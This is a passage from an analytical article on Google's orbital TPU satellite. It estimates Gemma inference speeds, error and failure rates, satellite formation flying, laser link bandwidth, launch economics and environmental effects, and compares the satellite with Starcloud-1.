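To produce a token, the chip has to read every parameter that takes part in the calculation. When it answers one query at a time, this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so the memory sets an upper bound on speed:

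tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver each second, about 1,640 gigabytes for Trillium. Generating each token with E2B requires reading about 2.3 billion parameters of 2 bytes each, or 4.6 gigabytes, so the model cannot exceed about 360 tokens per second. The table gives the same calculation for the other models on one Trillium chip, assuming that a token averages three-quarters of an English word.

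| Gemma 4 model | Bits per parameter | Memory needed | Read per token | Most tokens per second | Most words in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 16 | 10 GB | 4.6 GB | 360 | 240,000 |
| E4B | 16 | 16 GB | 9 GB | 180 | 120,000 |
| 31B | 16 | 62 GB | 62 GB | Does not fit on one chip | None |
| 31B | 4 | 15.5 GB | 15.5 GB | 105 | 70,000 |

A 15-minute session could therefore produce at most about as much text as a short novel or two long ones. A 20-minute session would produce a third more. On Ironwood, whose memory is about 4.5 times as fast, all the speeds would rise by that factor.

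Real speeds will be lower. Google DeepMind reports that Satlyt's compressed E2B generated 19 tokens per second on the Jetson. The Jetson's memory delivers at least 68 gigabytes per second, so the formula gives an upper bound of at least 59 tokens per second, about three times the measured speed. If the TPU also reached only a third of its bound, E2B would generate about 80,000 words in a session. Starting the chip and loading the model would also use some of the 15 minutes.

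These figures are for one query at a time. The chip can also answer many queries together, reading each parameter once and using it for all of them. This produces far more text per second, because a single query leaves the multipliers almost idle. Google lists Trillium at 918 trillion operations per second. At 360 tokens per second, E2B needs about 1.7 trillion, less than 0.2 percent of that. Keeping the multipliers fully busy would take about 560 queries at once.

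A data center chip is a poor choice for answering single questions. Satlyt's processor drew about 11 watts, or roughly 0.6 joules per token. A TPU that drew 150 to 300 watts while writing 360 tokens per second would use about the same, 0.4 to 0.8 joules per token. A satellite operator who wanted only short answers to occasional questions could fly the small computer and save most of the weight. The TPU justifies its power draw only when it handles many queries, which is how Google uses it on the ground.

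A simple query run on its own makes the chip read its memory at nearly full speed but barely uses the multipliers. In the proton beam, most silent errors seemed to come from the processor's logic and its small on-chip memory. A particle that strikes an idle multiplier does no harm, so a year of single queries could make the chip look more reliable than it would be in normal service. Large batches would test it properly, as would long prompts, because the chip processes all of a prompt's tokens together. Both would also draw more power and produce more heat, which could shorten the sessions.

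### How much the haiku proves

The 12-word haiku is good evidence that the radio, the host, the software and at least one TPU with its memory worked together after the launch. The model's parameters must also have been largely intact, because a badly corrupted model usually produces nonsense, and Gemma's poem followed the five-seven-five syllable pattern.

The haiku provides almost no evidence about error rates. Google's beam test suggests that radiation would spoil about one in 3 million one-second answers. If the true rate in orbit were a thousand times higher, the chip would still get 2,999 out of 3,000 such answers right. A particle that flipped a bit or two might also have produced a slightly different haiku that looked just as good. Google could rule this out by running the prompt on the ground with the same settings, but it does not appear to have said whether it did.

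The haiku is also a weak test of cooling. A chip that draws 300 watts for one second gives off 300 joules, enough to warm a kilogram of aluminum by a third of a degree Celsius. Google needs to run full-length sessions at full load to learn whether the heat pipes and radiators work as well in orbit as they did in the vacuum chamber.

Information Age greatly overstates the result when it writes that Google has confirmed the viability of large-scale AI data centers in space. The article quotes a more modest claim from Beals, that the chips "have officially earned their space wings", which is fair because they have started up and answered a question.

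### A year of queries

Google has not published a schedule for the satellite's planned year of work. EconoTimes reports that Google will next collect performance data while the TPUs are exposed to orbital temperatures and radiation. The results could inform the two-satellite mission planned for 2027. As of early December 2026, Google did not appear to have released any temperatures, error counts or running times from the MVP.

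Running time will be the most important of these, because an error count means little without it. From the end of October, Google had about 336 days left in its planned year. One 15-minute session a day would give 84 hours of computing over that period, and one per orbit would give about 1,260. Zero errors in 84 hours would be unsurprising even if the chips were several times more sensitive than the beam test suggested. A single TPU on the ground could rerun all 1,260 hours for comparison in less than eight weeks, so Google can check everything.

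The most thorough check would compare the numbers inside the model as well as the words. Sending those numbers down is impractical because a 300-token answer comes with about 156 megabytes of scores (260,000 scores per token at 2 bytes each). Instead, the satellite could compute a checksum, a short number that almost always changes if any of the data changes. Google could calculate the correct checksums on the ground and upload them with the prompts. The host would then report only the mismatches and save the raw scores from those runs for engineers to examine.

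The record of each mismatch should include the time, the satellite's position and the chip's temperature, because both heat and radiation can cause errors. Radiation errors would cluster over the South Atlantic, while overheating errors would cluster near the end of long sessions, wherever the satellite is. With only a few errors in the year, these records may be the only way to tell the causes apart.

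Running Gemma tests only part of the memory. E2B takes up 10 of a Trillium chip's 32 gigabytes, and a flipped bit in the other 22 would not affect its answers. Google could fill that space with known patterns and read them back, as its researchers did in the proton beam. Using the same programs as the beam test would also let Google compare the results directly, which is harder with Gemma because it is a different workload.

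Having four chips could also help Google tell radiation damage from wear caused by repeated heating. All four absorb about the same radiation, but only the chips in use heat up and cool down in every session. Google could run three regularly and leave the fourth mostly off, with a short test every month or so. If only the three busy chips began to make errors, the likely cause would be the repeated heating, but if all four got worse together, Google would have reason to suspect radiation. With so few chips, one faulty part could give a misleading result, and the fourth chip would add almost nothing to the count of errors during normal running.

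Google should also record how fast the model runs. Many processors slow down automatically when they get too hot, so a chip in orbit could give correct answers for a year and still do less work than the same chip on the ground. Comparing tokens per second at the start and end of each session would show whether this happens. Repeating the measurement at the same temperature over months would show whether the chip is slowing down with age.

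## What one satellite can and cannot show

Starcloud, a startup near Seattle that also wants to build orbital data centers, had already run a language model on a data center chip in orbit ten months before the MVP launched. Its first satellite is the closest comparison for Google's.

### Starcloud-1

Starcloud-1 launched on a Falcon 9 on 2 November 2025 carrying one Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies use by the thousands on the ground. Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU* compares the satellite's size and weight to a dorm-room refrigerator's. GeekWire gives its mass as 130 pounds, about 60 kilograms.

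In December, Starcloud reported that it had trained a language model in space, which nobody had done before. The small model, called NanoGPT, was trained on the complete works of Shakespeare and produced sentences like "They can it like you from me speak." Starcloud also reported running a Google model that was already trained. Its response to a request for a witty first statement began with "Greetings, Earthlings!", and its output was much better than NanoGPT's.

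This second model was almost certainly Gemma, although NPR and Starcloud's website both describe it as a version of Gemini. The model's reply gave its name as Gemma, and Starcloud's page quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, congratulating the company on using "our highly efficient open source Gemma models". Google also keeps Gemini's parameters private, so a startup could not simply have loaded them onto a satellite.

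Starcloud's training run was probably very short. NanoGPT is a small public program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and its standard Shakespeare exercise takes a few minutes on one data center chip. At the error rate Google measured for a TPU, a chip in orbit would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a silent error in three minutes. If Starcloud ran something like the standard exercise, its success is almost no evidence about whether long training runs can tolerate radiation.

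Starcloud does not seem to have published how much power Starcloud-1 generates, but two interviews allow an estimate. GeekWire reported that the next satellite, Starcloud-2, would generate about 100 times as much. In SpaceNews' *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites*, chief executive Philip Johnston describes Starcloud-2 as an 8-kilowatt spacecraft. That would give Starcloud-1 about 80 watts, although the plans may have changed in the five months between the interviews. An H100 draws 350 to 700 watts at full load, depending on the version, so 80 watts could run it at full load less than a quarter of the time, even in constant sunlight with nothing else switched on.

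| | Starcloud-1 | Suncatcher MVP |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2 November 2025 | 1 October 2026 |
| AI chips | One Nvidia H100 | Four Google TPUs |
| Mass | About 60 kg | Not found; perhaps a few hundred kg |
| Solar power | About 80 W (calculated) | About 1,000 W |
| Models run | NanoGPT, trained in orbit; Gemma | Gemma 4 |
| Time since launch, early December 2026 | 13 months | 2 months |
| Results made public | Sample answers | Sample answers |
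| Error counts, chip temperatures, running hours | Not found | Not found |

A single Trillium TPU is about as fast as the H100 on Starcloud's satellite. Google rates Trillium at 918 trillion operations per second, and Nvidia rates the H100 at roughly 760 to 990 trillion. The H100 has more memory, 80 gigabytes against Trillium's 32. The MVP has four TPUs and around 12 times the solar power of Starcloud's satellite, although it reportedly runs only one TPU at a time. Johnston told GeekWire that Google's planned demonstration was "less powerful than the one we've got in orbit", which would be wrong for the MVP. He was talking about the two satellites due in 2027, because Google had not yet announced the MVP.

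### What the MVP adds

Starcloud had already shown that a data center chip, the H100, can survive a launch and be used to answer questions in orbit. Johnston told SpaceNews that the company now has "an enormous amount of telemetry" on how such chips behave there. Outsiders have seen little of it, so they can't tell whether the H100 has made no errors or hundreds. SatNOGS's *STARCLOUD-1*, an entry in a database run by volunteers who listen to satellites' radio signals, lists the spacecraft as operational, but its radio could work even if the H100 had failed.

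Google could not have learned all it needed from Starcloud's telemetry, because a chip's sensitivity to radiation depends on its circuits and manufacturing process. The MVP tests the TPU itself, using four chips instead of one.

The MVP may be most useful as a check on Google's ground radiation tests. Google published the TPU's error rates in a proton beam before the launch, and counting errors in orbit would show roughly how well such a test predicts them for a large AI chip. Starcloud has done three rounds of proton tests and one with heavy ions, which Google's paper doesn't cover, and Johnston says the company uses the data to choose shielding and software. Other companies can use Google's results too if it releases its error counts and running hours. Releasing only output such as poems would add little to what Starcloud-1 already showed the public.

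### A cluster of 81 satellites

Google's eventual satellites would each carry dozens of TPUs and work in groups. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give an example with 81 satellites at an average altitude of 650 kilometers, all within 1 kilometer of the one at the center. Neighboring satellites would be about 100 to 200 meters apart. Some companies have instead proposed single spacecraft larger than any rocket can carry. People or robots would have to assemble these in orbit, and the spacecraft would be harder to steer away from debris.

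Gravity keeps this tight formation together with little steering. Each satellite follows its own orbit around the Earth, and all the orbits take the same time, about 98 minutes. A satellite at the edge of the cluster has a slightly elongated orbit. It dips 500 meters below the central satellite, where it moves faster and pulls ahead, and half an orbit later it rises 500 meters above, where it moves more slowly and falls behind. Seen from the center, it traces an ellipse 2 kilometers long and 1 kilometer high once per orbit. The whole cluster turns this way without using engines.

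The Earth's equatorial bulge slowly distorts the pattern. Changing the ellipse's proportions from 2:1 to 2:1.0037 cancels most of this distortion, according to the paper's simulations. Correcting the remaining drift for a satellite 1 kilometer out would take less than 3 meters per second of velocity change a year, or less than 15 meters per second over a five-year life, which a small thruster can supply. Air resistance adds to the drift when it slows some satellites more than others.

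All 81 satellites lie in a single plane. In a dawn-dusk orbit, that plane roughly faces the Sun, so the satellites should rarely shade each other.

A failed satellite is a bigger worry because it could drift into a neighbor. Satellites in this formation move relative to their neighbors at up to about 20 centimeters per second, and at that speed one would cover 100 meters in about eight minutes. The collision would be slow by the standards of space, but it could still wreck a solar panel. A satellite can keep its place in the formation without working TPUs but not without working thrusters, so the operator needs a reliable satellite bus as well as reliable chips.

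### Why the links must be so fast

The satellites fly this close so that their chips can work together on one model. A large model's grids of parameters don't fit on one chip, so engineers give each chip a slice of every grid. Each chip then calculates only part of a result, and the chips must exchange their parts before they can start the next layer. A model with 100 layers might require 200 such exchanges for each token it produces.

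Distance alone would make this impractical for satellites that are far apart. Light takes 17 milliseconds to travel 5,000 kilometers, so 200 exchanges would add more than three seconds to every token. Over 200 meters, the same exchanges would add about an eighth of a millisecond.

The amount of data is as big a problem. In Google's data centers, each TPU exchanges hundreds of gigabits per second with its neighbors. If each of 36 chips on one satellite sent 300 gigabits per second to chips on the next, the link would have to carry 10.8 terabits (trillion bits) per second. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues set a similar target of about 10 terabits per second for each link. A satellite in the middle of a cluster has several neighbors, so its links would carry tens of terabits per second in total. Commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second.

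A slow link between satellites would delay training. Suppose each satellite holds a full copy of a 400-billion-parameter model and trains on different text. After every step, the satellites must share their updates so that the copies stay the same. At 2 bytes per parameter, one full set of updates is 800 gigabytes, or 6.4 terabits. The table assumes that the chips compute for five seconds per step and then wait while one set of updates crosses the link.

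| Link speed | Time to send the updates | Share of time the chips wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second (fastest commercial laser links) | 64 s | 93% |
| 800 gigabits per second (Google's bench test) | 8 s | 62% |
| 10 terabits per second (Google's target for one link) | 0.64 s | 11% |
| 30 terabits per second (three such links) | 0.21 s | 4% |

Real systems do better than this because they send some updates while the chips are still calculating. They can also compress the updates, but neither method is likely to make up for a link that is a hundred times too slow.

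Google wants to get the speed from existing data center equipment. Data centers send many colors of infrared light down one optical fiber, each carrying its own stream of data. A satellite could send 24 of these streams through one small telescope at 400 gigabits per second each, for a total of 9.6 terabits per second. But the receivers need much more light than a normal satellite link delivers. A laser beam spreads as it travels, and after 5,000 kilometers it is at least 190 meters wide, so a 10-centimeter telescope would catch under two millionths of a watt from a 5-watt laser. The receivers for 24 streams need about 150 times that much.

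Halving the distance quadruples the light that arrives, so the full set of colors would work at up to about 300 kilometers. At much shorter distances, engineers can fit several beams into the same telescope area, with four at 1.25 kilometers and 16 at 320 meters. The satellites would be spaced hundreds of meters apart mainly to allow these extra beams, since a single beam would reach the 10-terabit target from much farther away.

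So far, Google has sent 800 gigabits per second each way between one pair of transceivers. Beals described this as a bench-scale demonstration, in which the light crossed a short stretch of open air in a laboratory. The speed is eight times that of the fastest commercial links between satellites and about a twelfth of the target. The demonstration also did not test aiming. According to the paper, the beam of a 5-kilometer link must stay within about 5 millimeters of its target while both satellites move and vibrate. Existing laser terminals can point that precisely.

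Not everyone thinks the links are worth building. Johnston told SpaceNews that Starcloud won't train models in space "anytime soon", because he thinks training would require docking satellites together into a large structure. He also predicts that training will be less than 1 percent of AI work in five years. He has a commercial reason to say so, since his satellites are meant for inference, but his technical point is fair. A satellite with 36 Trillium chips would have about 1,150 gigabytes of memory, so it could hold the 400-billion-parameter model from the example and answer queries without using other satellites. Google needs tight formations only if it wants to train in orbit or run models too large for one satellite.

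The results also have to be sent to the ground. Radio is enough for a pilot project, according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, but a large service would need lasers that work despite atmospheric turbulence, which bends and blurs the beam. In 2023, NASA's TBIRD experiment sent 200 gigabits per second from orbit, the record according to the paper. Clouds can block the beam completely, so the operator would need ground stations in several places with different weather.

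### Two satellites in 2027 and several in 2029

The two satellites Planet is building for 2027 will be Google's first test of a laser link in orbit. Planet says they will fly in tandem with high-bandwidth links between them. Their separation, link speed and number of chips are not public. A link of 100 gigabits per second would show that the satellites can find each other and stay locked on, which other satellites already do, but a link of several terabits per second would be new.

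Two satellites can't show how a cluster behaves. They have one link and one distance to control, whereas a satellite in the middle of the 81-satellite cluster has eight close neighbors, and each move it makes changes its distance from all of them.

After the MVP, Google plans to launch several computing satellites on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket in the first quarter of 2029, according to Reuters. Each will have roughly as much computing capacity as a rack of servers in an ordinary data center. Depending on the type of rack, each satellite would need between five and more than a hundred times the MVP's power.

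With a rocket to itself, Google can choose an orbit in near-continuous sunlight, which the MVP probably doesn't get. New Glenn can lift about 45 metric tons to low orbit, far more than the weight of several satellites the size of SpaceX's Starlinks. Google's satellites may be much heavier than Starlinks, or their folded panels and radiators may fill the rocket before weight becomes the limit.

The 2029 launch date depends on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket. Foust reports in *Blue Origin To Test New Glenn Upper Stages At Stennis* that a New Glenn exploded during a ground test on 28 May 2026 and that the company was rebuilding its launch complex at Cape Canaveral in July. Google placed its order despite the explosion, only three weeks after announcing the MVP's first result and with most of that satellite's year-long mission still ahead. The decision to go on to a bigger test therefore can't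 have depended much on the MVP's findings, although they can still affect the design of the 2029 satellites.

### From four chips to a data center

Even if the MVP does everything Google hopes and its four chips work for a year, several more things must be true before orbital data centers are practical.

| What must be true | Does the MVP test it? | Next planned test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TPUs survive launch and compute correctly in orbit | Yes | The 2027 pair |
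| Satellites can cool their chips without a break | In part, in short sessions | Starcloud-2 in 2027; Google's 2029 satellites |
| Enough chips keep working for years without repair | Barely, with four chips for one year | Google's 2029 satellites |
| Satellites can share a large model by laser | No | The 2027 pair, for a single link |
| Launch is cheap enough | No | None; it depends on the rocket companies |

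Cooling is the condition whose physics is least in doubt. A radiator of about 1.8 square meters could remove the MVP's 1,000 watts indefinitely, so continuous cooling is possible, but engineers don't know how light they can make the cooling system. The MVP can confirm that heat moves from the chips to the radiators as Google's computer model predicts, which will help engineers size the next radiators. It can't show how the hardware holds up under constant load, because even a session on every orbit would add up to less than two months of running time in a year.

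Starcloud may answer the cooling question first. Johnston told SpaceNews that the company has designed a large folding radiator for Starcloud-2 that weighs about a tenth as much per watt as those on the International Space Station and costs about a hundredth as much. The Next Web's *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book* reports that two of these satellites have places on rideshare flights in 2027. If they can run at near 8 kilowatts for hours at a time, they will provide better evidence about cooling than the MVP can.

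### Chips that nobody can replace

The strongest objection in NPR's report to the idea is Brandon Lucia's estimate that upkeep is 10 to 100 times as costly and complex in orbit as on Earth. Lucia concluded that "there has to be a big payoff".

If a data center on the ground spends 2 percent of the price of its hardware on repairs each year, the same repairs in orbit would take 20 percent at the low end of that range, where they cost ten times as much. That is painful but conceivable. At the high end, where they cost 100 times as much, they would take 200 percent, and it would be cheaper to discard the hardware and launch new machines twice a year.

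An operator can avoid repairs by launching more chips than the service needs and letting some fail, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call the simplest solution. If 3 percent of the chips fail each year, 14 percent will have failed after five years, and the operator has to launch about 16 percent extra to finish with a full set. At 10 percent a year, 41 percent will have failed, and the operator needs about 70 percent extra. Spares are expensive. Johnston told GeekWire that the chips are "by far the most expensive part", costing much more than the satellite around them.

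Lucia's objection therefore depends on the share of chips that fail each year in orbit, and the MVP can provide very little evidence about that share. Even if a tenth of all TPUs failed each year, the four on the satellite would have a 66 percent chance of all surviving the year. If all four did survive, Google could rule out only failure rates above about 53 percent, with 95 percent confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 3 percent, Google would need about 98 chips to run for a year without a failure. The 2029 satellites might carry that many between them.

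Engineers can fix many faults without a technician on site, for example by restarting a crashed computer or replacing its software by radio. *AI Infrastructure in Space* treats such recovery after launch as a central problem for anyone who wants to offer a service from orbit, and the MVP is a reasonable place to practice it.

### What launch would have to cost

Google's economic case depends on launch prices falling to $200 per kilogram by about 2035. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use $3,600 as today's price for a Falcon 9, while ARK Invest puts SpaceX's cost at about $1,000. On these estimates, the price has to fall to between a fifth and an eighteenth of its present level.

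The forecast extends a past trend in which, according to the paper, SpaceX's price per kilogram has fallen by about 20 percent each time the total mass it has launched has doubled. The calculation starts with the Falcon Heavy rocket, when the price was about $1,800 per kilogram and SpaceX had launched about 400 metric tons in total. Reaching $200 would take nearly ten doublings, or another 370,000 metric tons. SpaceX's new Starship would have to fly about 1,800 times with 200 tons on board, or 180 times a year for ten years. Reaching $300 would take about 70 percent fewer flights.

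Customers' prices may not follow this curve. SpaceX has launched several thousand tons since Falcon Heavy appeared, mostly its own Starlink satellites. That is at least three doublings, which should have brought the price down to about $920. ARK Invest's estimate of SpaceX's cost is close to that, but the price in Google's paper is nearly four times as high. SpaceX seems to have kept much of the saving, which it can do because it has few competitors. According to the paper, estimates of SpaceX's profit margin run as high as 75 percent, and competition from companies like Blue Origin should bring it down. Google may have placed its New Glenn order with Blue Origin partly to encourage that competition.

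Even a launch price of $200 per kilogram would not make computing in orbit as cheap as on the ground. At that price, launching even a light satellite would cost about as much as powering a data center on the ground. This comparison leaves out the chips, which both need, as well as the building on the ground and the satellite itself, and satellites have so far been expensive to make. The paper says this is not a full economic study.

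Other estimates of the break-even launch price differ by a factor of five. Johnston says Starcloud will beat most ground data centers once launching on Starship costs less than about $500 per kilogram. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, which models total costs, finds that orbital data centers become competitive at around $100 per kilogram, and only if servers and cooling systems get somewhat lighter. At $50, with much lighter equipment, they might save money.

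Starcloud's sales contract fits Forethought's figure better than Johnston's. The company has agreed to supply 10 gigawatts to Crusoe, which builds data centers, for five years from 2032 at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. That would bring in about $1,300 per kilowatt over the five years. Starcloud's planned full-size satellites would weigh three tons and supply 200 kilowatts, or 15 kilograms per kilowatt. At $500 per kilogram, launching a kilowatt would cost $7,500, nearly six times what Crusoe would pay for it. Launch prices would have to fall to about $88 per kilogram for the income to cover the launch, and that would leave nothing to pay for the satellite. Satellites that lasted longer than five years or higher prices from later customers would help.

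Beals is more cautious than Johnston. He expects the crossover to take more than five years, which means late 2031 at the earliest and is consistent with the paper's date for $200 launches. He told NPR that technical success "doesn't help a lot" if the price never comes down. He expects some kinds of computing to suit space and others to suit Earth for a long time, though the share in space may grow until most computing happens there.

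### Pollution from launch and re-entry

NPR also raises environmental concerns, since rockets burn carbon-based fuels and old satellites burn up in the atmosphere. The carbon dioxide from launches looks manageable. A Falcon 9 burns about 150 metric tons of kerosene to lift up to 17 tons, producing roughly 28 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilogram of payload. For a satellite like the Starlink v2 mini, this comes to about 13 grams per kilowatt-hour over five years, compared with about 400 for electricity from natural gas. The figure excludes emissions from building the satellite and rocket.

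Soot and metal are harder to assess. Kerosene rockets leave soot high in the atmosphere, where it stays much longer than it would near the ground. A gigawatt of satellites as light per kilowatt as the Starlink v2 mini would weigh about 20,500 metric tons. If they were replaced every five years, about 4,100 tons would burn up in the atmosphere each year. Much of that would be aluminum, which turns into fine oxide particles as it burns, and researchers are still working out how much these particles damage the ozone layer.
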